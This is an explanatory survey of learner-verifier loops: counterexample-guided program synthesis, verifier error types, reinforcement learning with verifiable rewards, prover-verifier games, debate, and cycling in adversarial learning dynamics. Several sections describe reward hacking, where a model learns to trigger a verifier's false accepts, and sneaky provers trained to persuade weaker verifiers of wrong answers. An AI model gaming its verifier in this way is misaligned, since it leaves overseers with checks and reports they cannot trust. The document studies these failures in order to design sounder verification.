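# Do learner-verifier loops converge when the verifier can be fooled?

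## The learner-verifier loop and how its verifier can be wrong

In a learner-verifier loop, a learner proposes an answer, a verifier checks it, and the result shapes the next proposal. Tools that write short programs from a specification work this way, as does much of the training of language models. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a coding task, an automatic check marks the attempt, and training makes attempts like those that passed more likely. The loop is attractive because checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

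The loop can check whether an answer is correct only through the verifier, and verifiers make mistakes. A test suite covers only some inputs, and a language model that grades answers can be swayed by their phrasing. The question is whether the loop still settles on a correct answer, settles on a wrong one that the verifier accepts, or never settles.

### A small run

The simplest version of the loop is in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), the learner looks for a program that works on a short list of stored inputs, and the verifier searches all possible inputs for one on which that program fails. Any such input, called a counterexample, goes onto the list, and the learner tries again. *Search-based Program Synthesis* (Alur, Singh and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a function that should return the larger of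 two integers, x and y. The specification requires the output to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them.

| Round | Stored inputs (x, y) | Proposed program | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | x | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | y | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) | x + y | (1, 1) |
| 5 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) | if x ≤ y then y, else x | none |

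The learner's route to an answer depends on which counterexamples the verifier returns. *Approaches for Synthesis Conjectures in an SMT Solver* (Reynolds, 2014) records a run on the same problem by a real SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas about numbers and other data can be true. In that run, the third counterexample was (2, 0) instead of (0, 0), and the solver went through one more wrong candidate, "if x ≤ 1 then 1, else x", before it reached the same answer.

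A verifier that tested only the three stored inputs would wrongly accept x + y in round 4, and the loop would stop and return it. The sum equals the larger number exactly when the smaller one is zero, which is true of all three inputs. Adding more tests in which the smaller number is zero would not expose the error.

A verifier can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving the learner a wrong example. Suppose it supplied the expected output along with each input, and a bug once made it give 1 as the larger of 1 and 2. The learner would store that example, and no correct program could then fit its list of examples.

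*Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (Löding, Madhusudan and Neider, 2015) defines two requirements that these faulty verifiers violate. The first, *progress*, requires the verifier to return nothing when the program is correct, and otherwise to return an example that rules the program out. The verifier that passes x + y violates this requirement. The second, *honesty*, requires that no returned example rule out a correct program, which the verifier with the bad label violates.

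### The same roles in other settings

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the learner is a language model and the verifier is an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with an answer key or running code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, reports that RLVR now underlies most open reasoning models.

In a prover-verifier game, the verifier learns too. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a verifier network to answer yes-or-no questions correctly, using messages from a stronger prover network that is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that answer is correct. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models and school mathematics. Each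 round first trains the verifier on solutions from earlier provers, then trains the prover against the new verifier. The prover is instructed sometimes to be helpful (convincing and correct) and sometimes to be sneaky (convincing and wrong). A later variant, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), splits the prover's work between a solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which puts it into a form that a weaker verifier can check.

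Debate adds a second arguer. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two agents argue for their answers before a human judge or a model that has learned to predict the human. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to write solutions and to critique them, while a weaker judge model stays frozen.

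Adversarial training is a less obvious example of the loop. The learner is a model, such as an image classifier, that its developers want to harden. The verifier is an attack that searches for an input the model gets wrong, and training then includes that input with its correct label. An attack that finds no such input counts as approval, which is mistaken if the model has a weakness that the attack missed.

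| Setting | Learner | Verifier | What the learner gets back | Is the verifier fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEGIS | Program synthesizer | Solver or test procedure | A counterexample, or none | Yes |
| Prover-verifier game | Prover | A second, usually weaker, model | A verdict or score | No, it trains too |
| Debate | Debaters, sometimes one model in both roles | Judge, human or model | A win or a loss | Often; a model of a human judge can go on learning |
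| Adversarial training | The model under attack | The attack | An input the model gets wrong, or none | The search method usually is, but it runs afresh on each new model; some attackers also train |
| RLVR | Language model | Answer checker, test suite, proof checker or judge model | A reward, often 0 or 1 | Usually |

Which component counts as the learner can depend on the point of view. Kirchner and colleagues point out that their procedure is also adversarial training of the verifier, and in that view the verifier is the learner and the sneaky prover is the attack. The settings also differ in how much feedback the learner gets. A synthesizer receives the input on which its program failed, while a language model in RLVR typically receives one number for a whole page of reasoning.

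### False accepts and false rejects

A false accept occurs when the verifier approves a wrong candidate, and a false reject occurs when it refuses a correct one. Much of the literature calls these "false positives" and "false negatives". *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives an example of a false accept in which code passes every available test but fails on an input the tests omit. A checker that compares text character by character makes a false reject when it refuses "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

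Both definitions depend on a standard of correctness that someone has to choose. Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer wants valid reasoning as well as a right final answer, then a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false accept. Formal proof has a similar gap between the intended problem and the formal statement meant to express it. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement.

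Error rates describe a verifier on a particular stream of candidates. The false-accept rate is the fraction of wrong candidates it accepts, and the false-reject rate is the fraction of correct candidates it rejects. Anil and colleagues instead use soundness and completeness, two terms from interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier. Their verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. Because soundness must hold against every prover, a low false-accept rate on a sample of past answers does not establish it.

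Few verifiers outside mathematics meet the exact definitions, so people relax them. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) allows each property an error rate and treats a protocol as valid when the two rates sum to less than one, so the verifier is more likely to accept a properly argued true claim than any false one. Kirchner and colleagues weaken soundness differently, by considering only provers of the same model family as the helpful one. In practice, they require only a low false-accept rate against a limited set of attacks.

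The word "incomplete" has two nearly opposite uses. Programmers call a test suite incomplete when it misses faults. Such a suite makes false accepts, so in the vocabulary above it is unsound. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats the general case, in which a verifier checks conditions that every correct answer must meet. An answer that fails any of these conditions is wrong, but one that passes them all may still be wrong. Logicians call a proof method incomplete when it may fail to prove true statements, and Reynolds uses the word this way to describe certain solver techniques. A verifier that accepts only what such a method can prove makes false rejects.

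Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, distinguish two queries a learner can make to its verifier. A correctness query must return a counterexample whenever the program is wrong, whereas a counterexample query may return nothing, either because the program is right or because the search failed. A search that runs out of time can cause a false accept if the loop treats "nothing found" as approval, or a false reject if the loop requires a proof before accepting.

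### Random and exploitable errors

Two verifiers with the same error rate can affect a learner very differently, depending on whether their errors are random or systematic. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. For example, a verifier makes random errors if it flips one in twenty verdicts, chosen at random. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on the question or on other features of the answer. For example, a verifier might accept any answer that contains a particular keyword.

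If a verifier's only fault is this keyword fault, and one wrong answer in a hundred contains the word, its false-accept rate is 1%. If the learner starts putting the word into every answer, the rate rises to 100%, even though the verifier hasn't changed. If the verifier instead accepted 1% of wrong answers at random, the rate would stay at 1% whatever the learner did. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses that the errors of weak test suites are like the keyword fault rather than random, since the same wrong program passes the same tests on every attempt.

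An exploitable error is a false accept that the learner can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi add the practical condition that the learner must come across the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. An error that the learner never triggers has no effect on training, even if an outside attacker could find it quickly. Systematic false rejects differ because the learner gains by avoiding the trigger. For example, if a checker rejects correct answers in one format, the learner can switch to another.

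### Policies, rewards and equilibria

In reinforcement learning, the learner is a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The basic training step samples some responses, gives each a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts the policy to make responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares responses to the same prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

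Suppose the model writes four answers and the verifier accepts one. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation about 0.43. The accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each rejected answer about −0.58. These advantages are the same even if the accepted answer is wrong. If the verifier accepts all four or rejects all four, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

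The true reward is the score that an exact verifier would give, and the proxy reward is the score from the verifier in use. When the verifier makes no false rejects, Moya and colleagues write the average proxy reward as the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an accepted wrong one. Training pushes up this sum, whether the increase comes from correct responses or accepted wrong ones. If a policy goes from 50% correct and 10% falsely accepted to 30% correct and 60% falsely accepted, its proxy reward rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while its true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.3. This pattern is usually called reward hacking.

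When both sides learn, each faces a changing target, and the natural places for training to settle are equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side, the leader, commits to a strategy first, knowing that the follower will then choose its best response. For example, an examiner who publishes the marking scheme before the exam is a leader, and a sensible examiner considers how candidates will exploit the scheme when writing it. The order matters in a prover-verifier game because a verifier that moves first has to choose a rule that will withstand whatever the prover does next. Neither definition guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium.

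### Stopping, stopping correctly, and speed

Asking whether a loop converges combines three questions: whether it stops changing, whether the candidate it stops at is correct, and how fast it gets there. On the first, Löding and colleagues distinguish convergence in the limit from convergence in finite time and prove theorems about both. Jha and Seshia include correctness in their definition of success: from some round on, the learner must keep to one program, and that program must meet the specification. They also assume that the verifier answers every query correctly. Without that assumption, the loop can stop at an incorrect program such as x + y. Speed depends on the number of rounds and the time taken by each proposal and each check.

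The possible outcomes are these.

- Correct convergence: the loop stops changing, and its final candidate is correct.
- Wrong convergence: the loop stops changing at a wrong candidate, typically one that the verifier falsely accepts.
- Cycling: learner and verifier keep returning to earlier strategies, as in the worry of Irving and colleagues that debaters might become honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then lose to them.
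- Plateau: the true reward rises and then stalls below the level that training with an exact verifier would reach.
- Collapse: the true reward falls during training, in the worst case to about the level of guessing.

These outcomes overlap somewhat. A plateau is often wrong convergence measured by degree instead of as right or wrong, and a collapsed policy may then stop changing. Egashira and colleagues also describe delay, in which the true reward lags behind that of a run with an exact verifier but ends up at about the same value. All of these are hard to identify from the proxy reward alone, because it can keep rising during a plateau or a collapse. Egashira and colleagues therefore use arithmetic, and Kenton and colleagues use mathematics problems with known answers, so that they can compute the true reward alongside the proxy reward used in training.

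## Proofs about program synthesis: when a counterexample loop stops

Termination is easiest to prove when the list of candidate programs is finite. If each counterexample rules out the program just proposed, and the learner proposes only programs that fit all its stored examples, then it never proposes the same program twice. With n candidates, at least one of them correct, the learner proposes at most n − 1 wrong programs before a correct one. Jha and Seshia use this argument for finite classes. It fails for infinite classes, because the learner can go on eliminating wrong programs forever.

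The theorems assume that the verifier is always right, which the paper states only informally. Without that assumption, part of the proof that the loop stops still holds, but the proof that it stops at a correct program does not.

### Infinite classes and limited verifiers

To compare verifiers, Jha and Seshia treat a program as the set of natural numbers it accepts. The learner receives a stream of good examples, which are numbers in the target set, and every number in that set eventually appears. It also receives counterexamples, which are numbers that its candidate accepts but the target does not. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on the target set, even if it never detects that it has.

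They then vary which counterexamples the verifier returns, and whether the learner can store every example or has only a fixed amount of memory. In the table, "weaker" means the learner can identify fewer families of targets than it could with arbitrary counterexamples and the same memory.

| What the verifier returns | Learner stores everything | Learner has fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| Any counterexample | Baseline | Baseline |
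| The smallest counterexample | Same | Same |
| Only counterexamples below a fixed size | Weaker | Weaker |
| Only counterexamples smaller than the largest good example so far | Weaker | Better for some families, worse for others |

Giving the learner the smallest counterexample adds nothing because the learner can find it from any other counterexample. If the verifier returns 40, the learner can query 0, 1, 2 and so on until one fails.

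The fixed size limit matters more because it describes a common kind of tool. Bounded model checking, for example, checks for failures only up to a set length. Suppose the target is either every natural number, or the even numbers plus the odd numbers up to some unknown cutoff. If the learner proposes "every number" and there is a cutoff, an unrestricted verifier returns an odd number above it. A verifier that checks only numbers below 1,000 returns no counterexample when the cutoff is above 1,000. The learner then has only good examples, and however many rounds it runs, it can't use them to distinguish "every number" from a cutoff that the examples haven't reached yet.

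The published proof uses a different family, in which each target contains all numbers above some threshold. That family doesn't show the gap, because the smallest good example reveals the threshold whatever the verifier does. The conclusion still holds. The proofs behind the last row of the table have similar holes. One of them takes for granted that a verifier would return the same counterexamples for two different targets. The two entries in that row are best treated as plausible but not settled.

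### How many counterexamples a finite class needs

For finite classes, the open question is how quickly the loop converges. Jha and Seshia prove that the number of examples the loop needs to identify its target is at least the teaching dimension of the class. This is the number of labelled examples a helpful teacher needs to single out the hardest program in the class. It is at most the size of the class minus one, and some classes reach that limit. For example, suppose a class has one program that always outputs 0 and n others that each output 1 only on a single input of their own. Singling out the always-0 program takes n examples, one for each of those inputs. Finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently.

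The bound holds only if the examples alone must determine the correct program. A learner that happens to propose the always-0 program first can stop without seeing any counterexamples if the verifier approves it. That approval is then the only evidence that the program is correct, which is enough if the verifier is exact.

### Three recipes for stopping

Löding and colleagues assume a verifier that rules out every wrong proposal (progress) and never rules out a correct program (honesty). If the learner proposes only programs consistent with its examples, and the class of candidate programs contains a correct one, the loop converges in the limit. That may take infinitely many rounds, so they give three ways to guarantee that the loop stops after finitely many.

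One way to guarantee that the loop stops is to use a finite class, as above. Another is for the learner to propose the simplest program that fits the examples, under a measure of complexity that puts only finitely many programs at or below each level. By honesty, any correct program T always fits the examples, so the learner never proposes anything more complex than T. Only finitely many programs are that simple, and by progress the learner never proposes the same one twice, so it must reach a correct one. Most existing synthesis tools that search by enumeration rely on this argument.

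The remaining recipe, which was new in their paper, instead proposes the largest candidate that fits. Suppose the target is a range of whole numbers, say 3 to 11. The learner first proposes the empty range, and the verifier has to return a number that belongs in the target, say 5. From then on, the learner proposes the widest range that contains 5 and fits the examples, starting with all whole numbers. If the verifier returns 20 as a number that doesn't belong, the upper end drops to 19. After one such cut on each side, only finitely many ranges remain. This recipe needs the verifier's examples, whereas the other two would work with only yes-or-no answers.

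### A verifier that misses errors

Suppose the verifier sometimes accepts a wrong program, but its counterexamples are always genuine. A loop over a finite class of programs still halts, since each round either removes a candidate or ends in acceptance. But it can halt at any wrong program the verifier accepts.

Suppose there are sixteen candidates of the form "output 1 if x is at least t, and 0 otherwise", with t from 0 to 15 and inputs from 0 to 15. The true value of t is 9, and the verifier tests only even inputs. It accepts the candidate t = 10, which is right on every even input and wrong only at x = 9. The tests can never distinguish t = 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on up to 13 from 14, so they sort the sixteen candidates into nine groups, made up of these seven pairs plus 0 and 15 on their own.

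Whether the loop ends at 9 or 10 depends on the learner. If it always proposes the smallest t that fits its examples, it works upward and reaches 9, whichever counterexamples the verifier picks. If it always proposes the largest, it works downward and stops at 10. The verifier has the same blind spot in both runs, and its responses don't show which run went wrong. To rule out every value except t = 9, the learner needs to see that input 8 gives 0 and that input 9 gives 1, and this verifier can never supply the second example.

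### A verifier that returns a false counterexample

A single false counterexample can permanently rule out the correct program. Suppose the verifier tests every input but once reports that the correct output for x = 9 is 0. Only candidates with t of 10 or more fit that report, and the learner never discards an example, so it can no longer propose the correct program. When the learner proposes t = 10, the verifier returns the only input on which that candidate fails, x = 9, this time with the correct output, 1. No candidate fits both examples, so the learner concludes that no solution exists and the loop ends. In an infinite class of programs, the loop may not end, because the learner may always find another program that fits the false example, and every such program is wrong.

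The simplest-first proof uses the verifier's honesty only to keep T among the candidates. One false counterexample is enough to remove T.

If at most k counterexamples are false and k is known, the learner can guard against them by keeping every candidate that disagrees with no more than k of the counterexamples received so far, counting repeats. It then never discards the correct program. Each wrong program can be proposed at most k + 1 times before it is discarded, and the verifier can wrongly reject the correct one at most k times. A class of n programs with one correct member therefore takes at most (n − 1)(k + 1) + k rejections. For the sixteen thresholds, allowing one false counterexample raises this bound from 15 to 31. The defence fails if the error is systematic, because then no fixed k is safe.

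### Many attempts

A low false-accept rate per candidate can still mean a high one per run. Suppose that each wrong candidate gets past the verifier with probability a, independently of the others. The chance that N wrong candidates all fail to get past is (1 − a)^N, so the chance of at least one false accept is

1 − (1 − a)^N.

With a = 0.01 and N = 100, this is about 63%. The risk reaches 50% after 69 wrong candidates. To keep it below 5%, a has to be about 0.0005 for 100 wrong candidates and about 0.00000005 for a million. Harder problems usually produce more wrong candidates before the first correct one, so the same verifier is less trustworthy on them.

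The same thing happens with a learner that samples each answer afresh, as a language model may. If 1% of its answers are correct, and the verifier accepts all the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

Running the verifier twice and requiring both runs to accept helps if the errors are independent between runs. The false-acceptance rate then falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the risk of accepting at least one of 100 wrong candidates falls from 63% to about 1%. If the error is deterministic, changing the test helps, because rerunning the same test repeats the error. For example, a verifier that tests only even inputs will accept t = 10 on every run.

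### Testing on random inputs

A verifier that draws fresh random inputs has no set of inputs that it always misses. If a candidate is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, it passes m random tests with probability (1 − ε)^m. The candidate t = 10 is wrong on one input in sixteen, so it passes 50 random tests about 4% of the time and 100 tests about 0.2% of the time.

Dana Angluin used this fact in work from 1987 on learning finite automata, which are simple machines that accept or reject strings. The original algorithm asks a teacher whether its current guess is exactly right, and Angluin showed that random tests can replace the question. The many-attempts problem comes up here as well, and the solution is to test later guesses harder. For guess number i, the verifier runs

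(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

tests, rounded up. A guess that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs then passes with probability at most δ/2^i. These probabilities add up to at most δ over the whole run, however long it is. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first guess needs 369 tests, the tenth 993 and the hundredth 7,232.

The guarantee is weaker than correctness in two ways. The accepted program may still be wrong, because the guarantee is only that, with probability at least 95%, it fails on at most 1% of inputs. The 1% bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so it doesn't cover later use of the program on other inputs.

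*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows experimentally how much the second limit can matter. A language model writes a program that simulates a physical system, and the checker accepts the program if it reproduces a sample of random movements. In one system, a cart moves along a track with a wall. A random run hits the wall with a probability between 0.317 and 0.0024, depending on where the wall stands. At the lowest probability, 100 independent runs would all miss the wall 79% of the time. A planner then uses the accepted program to steer the cart towards a large reward beyond the wall.

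In this system and a similar one with a pendulum, whenever the sample missed the obstacle, the checker accepted a program that left it out. A planner using a model without the wall drove the cart into it in every episode and lost nearly all the available reward. The checker's provable guarantee covered only the places where random movements often go, and about 2% of the planner's queries fell there. When the sample included contact with the obstacle in these two systems, OpenAI's GPT-5 models wrote exactly the right rule in 105 of 111 attempts, so the learner was not the weak point. In a third system, where the obstacle was a two-dimensional region, none of 156 attempts recovered the rule even with the evidence in the sample, so better coverage is not always enough.

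### Proof engines that cannot prove every true statement

Proof engines tend to err in the opposite direction, making false rejects but no false accepts. Many questions about programs belong to logics in which no algorithm can decide every statement, so the engine translates the question into a simpler logic that a solver can decide. If the translated statement is provable, the original is true, but the original may also be true when the translation isn't provable.

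In *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines*, Neider, Garg and colleagues (2017) build a counterexample loop around such an engine. Their learner looks for invariants, statements that hold on every pass through a program's loop and that let the engine prove the program correct. When a proof fails, the solver returns a situation in which the translated statement is false, but that situation may be impossible in the real program. Storing it as a counterexample could make the learner permanently reject a correct invariant.

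Their engine instead returns information about why the proof failed. The learner builds its candidates from a fixed set of basic statements, such as "this list is sorted". The engine checks which of these hold in the solver's situation and derives a constraint from them, for example that no later candidate may be stronger than a certain formula, because the engine couldn't prove that formula either. The learner is now searching for an invariant that this engine can prove, not just one that is true, so rejecting a true invariant that the engine can't prove no longer counts as an error.

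The method requires that if the engine cannot prove a conclusion from certain premises, it also cannot prove a stronger conclusion from those premises or the same conclusion from weaker ones. Neider and colleagues show that if the engine meets this requirement, the set of basic statements is finite, and the engine can prove at least one invariant, then the loop finds such an invariant in finite time. The proof repeats the finite-class argument, with "provable" in place of "correct".

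One of their examples is a program that computes the inverse B of an array A. The learner can state in two ways that A[B[x]] = x for every x in range. The second statement adds a condition that is always true, which doesn't change the meaning but prompts the solver to try the right values of x. The learner first proposes both statements together, and the engine cannot prove them. It returns a constraint that steers the learner away from the first statement. The learner then proposes only the second, and the proof succeeds. The loop has dropped a true statement, but this doesn't affect the result because the remaining statement is equivalent.

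The prototype found invariants for all 82 routines in a collection of standard operations on lists and trees. The median time was below ten seconds in most of the ten groups, and the slowest routine took 28 minutes. The prototype also succeeded on all twelve programs in a second set, whose specifications cover every element of an array or every number in a range, and took less than a minute on each. The learner considered only combinations of basic statements joined by "and". With n basic statements there are 2^n such combinations, but the algorithm needs at most n + 1 rounds, and in practice it needed fewer, such as 313 rounds with 768 basic statements. These results show that the loop is fast when its conditions hold, but not how often they hold, because the basic statements came from templates suited to the type of program, and in the list and tree collection combinations of them were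 always enough for a proof.

### Numerical errors and black-box verifiers

Solvers for equations over the real numbers are also subject to rounding errors. *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) describes solvers that are always right when they report that a formula has no solution, but may report a solution that holds only after a small change to the formula. In a counterexample loop, a report that no counterexample exists is therefore reliable, but a reported counterexample may not be real.

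*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) analyzes how an inexact solver affects the loop. The task is to find an x such that f(x, y) ≥ 0 for every y, and a counterexample is a y for which f(x, y) is negative. An inexact solver may return a false counterexample, a y for which f(x, y) is really zero or slightly positive. The loop then adds the requirement that f be at least zero at that y. Every true solution meets this requirement, but so does the current candidate, so the search stops narrowing. The algorithm can then accept a region that contains no solution, not even an approximate one.

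Their remedy is to search only for clear violations. Suppose the user will tolerate f as low as −0.01 and the solver's error is at most 0.001. The loop searches for a y at which f is −0.005 or less. If the solver returns one, f there is at most −0.004, so the counterexample is genuine. If it finds none, f is above −0.005 everywhere, which is within the tolerance. The method works whenever the margin, here 0.005, lies strictly between the solver's error and the user's tolerance. It also needs a known bound on the error, which numerical solvers have and test suites generally lack.

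Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia (2021), in *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles*, consider verifiers that include black-box components, such as an external program that tests whether a number is prime. With no restrictions on these components, the solver can derive contradictory conclusions, or reach a conclusion that a later response overturns. They avoid both problems in a restricted setting where each component always gives the same output for the same input, and the solver only records those outputs. This keeps the logic sound, but a component can meet the condition and still be wrong, such as a primality test that always reports 91 as prime.

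### Controllers with certificates

In control engineering, the loop can search for a controller together with a proof that it works. The proof is often a control Lyapunov function, which resembles an energy level that the controller can always lower until the system comes to rest. *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2018) describes a loop in which a learner proposes a function, a verifier looks for a state where it fails, and a demonstrator, which can be a human expert or a planning program, supplies a suitable control action for that state.

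The function is a weighted sum of r fixed terms, so the learner chooses r real numbers, with infinitely many possible choices. The loop still stops, because each counterexample rules out part of the space of possible weights. If the learner always proposes the centre of the largest ellipsoid inside the remaining space, each cut removes at least a fraction 1/r of the volume. The loop ends without a solution once the volume falls below a chosen precision, so the number of rounds grows at most as the square of r. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) gives a bound that grows only in proportion to r. For 100 weights and a starting range 1,000 times the precision, the first bound is about 69,000 rounds and the second about 5,900.

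Bad advice from the demonstrator can rule out every good function, in which case the loop reports failure. It cannot produce a wrong certificate, because the verifier checks each candidate without the demonstrator's help. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the same division of labour, with an imprecise neural network as the learner and a formal verifier. This combination has worked for many kinds of certificate. Mistakes in proposing candidates can add rounds or prevent the loop from finding an answer, but only a mistake in the check can lead to a wrong result.

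### Language models as learners

The termination proof for finite classes also assumes a learner that never returns to a refuted program, but a language model may repeat one even when its prompt includes past failures. *AutoCedar* (2026), a system that writes access-control policies, identifies this as the property that a language model fails to provide. It still checks every accepted policy against the full target. Software around the model can restore the missing property by rejecting any proposal that fails a stored counterexample, though the model may then need many attempts to produce something new.

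Other systems stop when they exhaust a budget. *ConVer* (2026), which generates the specifications needed to verify a program piece by piece, allows up to ten rounds across two stages and then reports the result as inconclusive. *Quokka* (2025), which has a language model propose loop invariants, also lets its verifier leave a question undecided but requires every definite answer to be correct. In both designs, exhausting the budget produces no answer rather than a false accept.

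*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) proves a convergence theorem for loops of this type using the probability that each attempt succeeds, instead of the elimination of candidate programs. It models the loop as four consecutive stages: writing code, compiling it, finding invariants, and running the solver. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, the loop finishes with probability one, after an average of 4/δ attempts, or 16 if δ is one quarter. The theorem concerns the time taken to reach a final state called "Verified", which false accepts at the solver stage would shorten.

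## Proofs about games: when two learners cycle

The proofs about CEGIS assume that once an input shows that a program is wrong, the program stays wrong for the rest of the run. This is no longer guaranteed when the verifier learns too, because a candidate that fails against the current verifier may succeed against the next one. Each side can then keep improving against the other's latest version while the pair makes no progress overall.

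### Best responses in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A learner and a verifier play the same game if the learner hides an error in part A or part B of a proof and the verifier has time to check only one part.

Suppose the learner and verifier take turns, and each plays a best response, the strategy that does best against the other's current one. The verifier is checking A, so the learner moves the error to B. The verifier switches to B, the learner moves the error back to A, and the verifier returns to A. Both are now back where they started, so the same four moves repeat forever.

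The only Nash equilibrium is for each side to choose between parts A and B with equal probability. The verifier then catches the error half the time, whatever the learner does. Alternating best responses don't reach this equilibrium, because a player whose opponent favors one part does best by choosing the same part every time.

### Gradient steps on xy

Neural networks learn by small gradient steps instead of jumping to a best response, but small steps can cycle too. Suppose one player chooses a number x and wants the product xy to be small, while the other chooses y and wants it to be large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so if both players move at once with step size η, the update is

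new x = x − ηy, new y = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding these gives (1 + η²)(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1 this is √1.01, or about 1.005, and after 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of about 1.64. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral, but the distance still grows with each step.

If the players take turns instead, the second player responds to the new x, which keeps x² + y² − ηxy constant. For step sizes below 2, the point therefore moves around the equilibrium on an ellipse. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that simultaneous steps diverge on this game and that alternating steps stay bounded without converging. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) finds the same contrast for bilinear games in general,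 where the payoff is linear in each player's variables.

The extragradient method does converge here. Each player takes a trial step, measures the slope at the trial point, and moves from the original point using that slope. On xy, each update with step size η multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below one when η is between 0 and 1. The table compares the three methods.

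| Update on xy | Distance after 100 steps with η = 0.1 (start = 1) | Average of all points visited |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | 1.64 | Moves away from equilibrium |
| Alternating gradient steps | Between about 0.95 and 1.05 | Approaches equilibrium, with error proportional to 1/t after t steps |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | Approaches equilibrium |

### Cycling and averages in zero-sum games

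*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that cycling is common. The paper studies a family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a running total of what each strategy would have earned so far and favours those with the highest totals, subject to a penalty that discourages putting all its probability on one strategy. The family includes versions of gradient steps and of multiplicative weights, a rule that raises a strategy's probability exponentially with its past payoff.

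The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It assumes that each player has finitely many strategies and knows exactly what each would earn, that learning runs in continuous time, and that some equilibrium gives every strategy a positive probability. Under these assumptions, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often.

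The proof combines two facts. First, the motion preserves volume in a suitable space, so a small ball of starting points can change shape but cannot shrink to a point. Second, some quantity stays constant along each path, which keeps the path from escaping to infinity. In a continuous version of the xy game, this quantity is the distance from equilibrium. Poincaré's recurrence theorem implies that a system with both properties keeps returning to its starting region.

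If no equilibrium uses every strategy, the strategies that no equilibrium uses die out, and play keeps cycling among the rest. Play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and each player uses just one strategy in it. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) notes that in discrete time, play drifts slowly away from equilibrium even in bilinear games. It also extends the cycling results to a large class of more complicated games.

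The players' average strategies behave better than their actual play. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned per round by using the best single strategy throughout. If the learner's regret is r and the verifier's is s, then when both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than r + s by switching. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that under their continuous-time rules, regret falls in proportion to 1/t, so the average strategies approach equilibrium even while actual play cycles. *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (2026) proves the same rate for averages of alternating gradient steps.

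In practice, this means using the average verifier instead of the latest one. In the proof-checking game, the latest verifier may check only A, and a learner who knows this can beat it every time. The average verifier picks one of its past versions at random, and no learner can beat it more than about half the time. These theorems don't justify averaging the weights of neural networks, because that isn't the same as choosing between networks at random.

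### What looking ahead repairs

Developers who want to use the final model need the current strategy (the last iterate) to converge, rather than the average. *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) proves that extragradient's last iterate converges at a geometric rate on bilinear games if the payoff matrix has full rank and the steps are not too large. On the game xy, a step size of about 0.71 cuts the distance to equilibrium to less than a millionth of its starting value in 100 steps.

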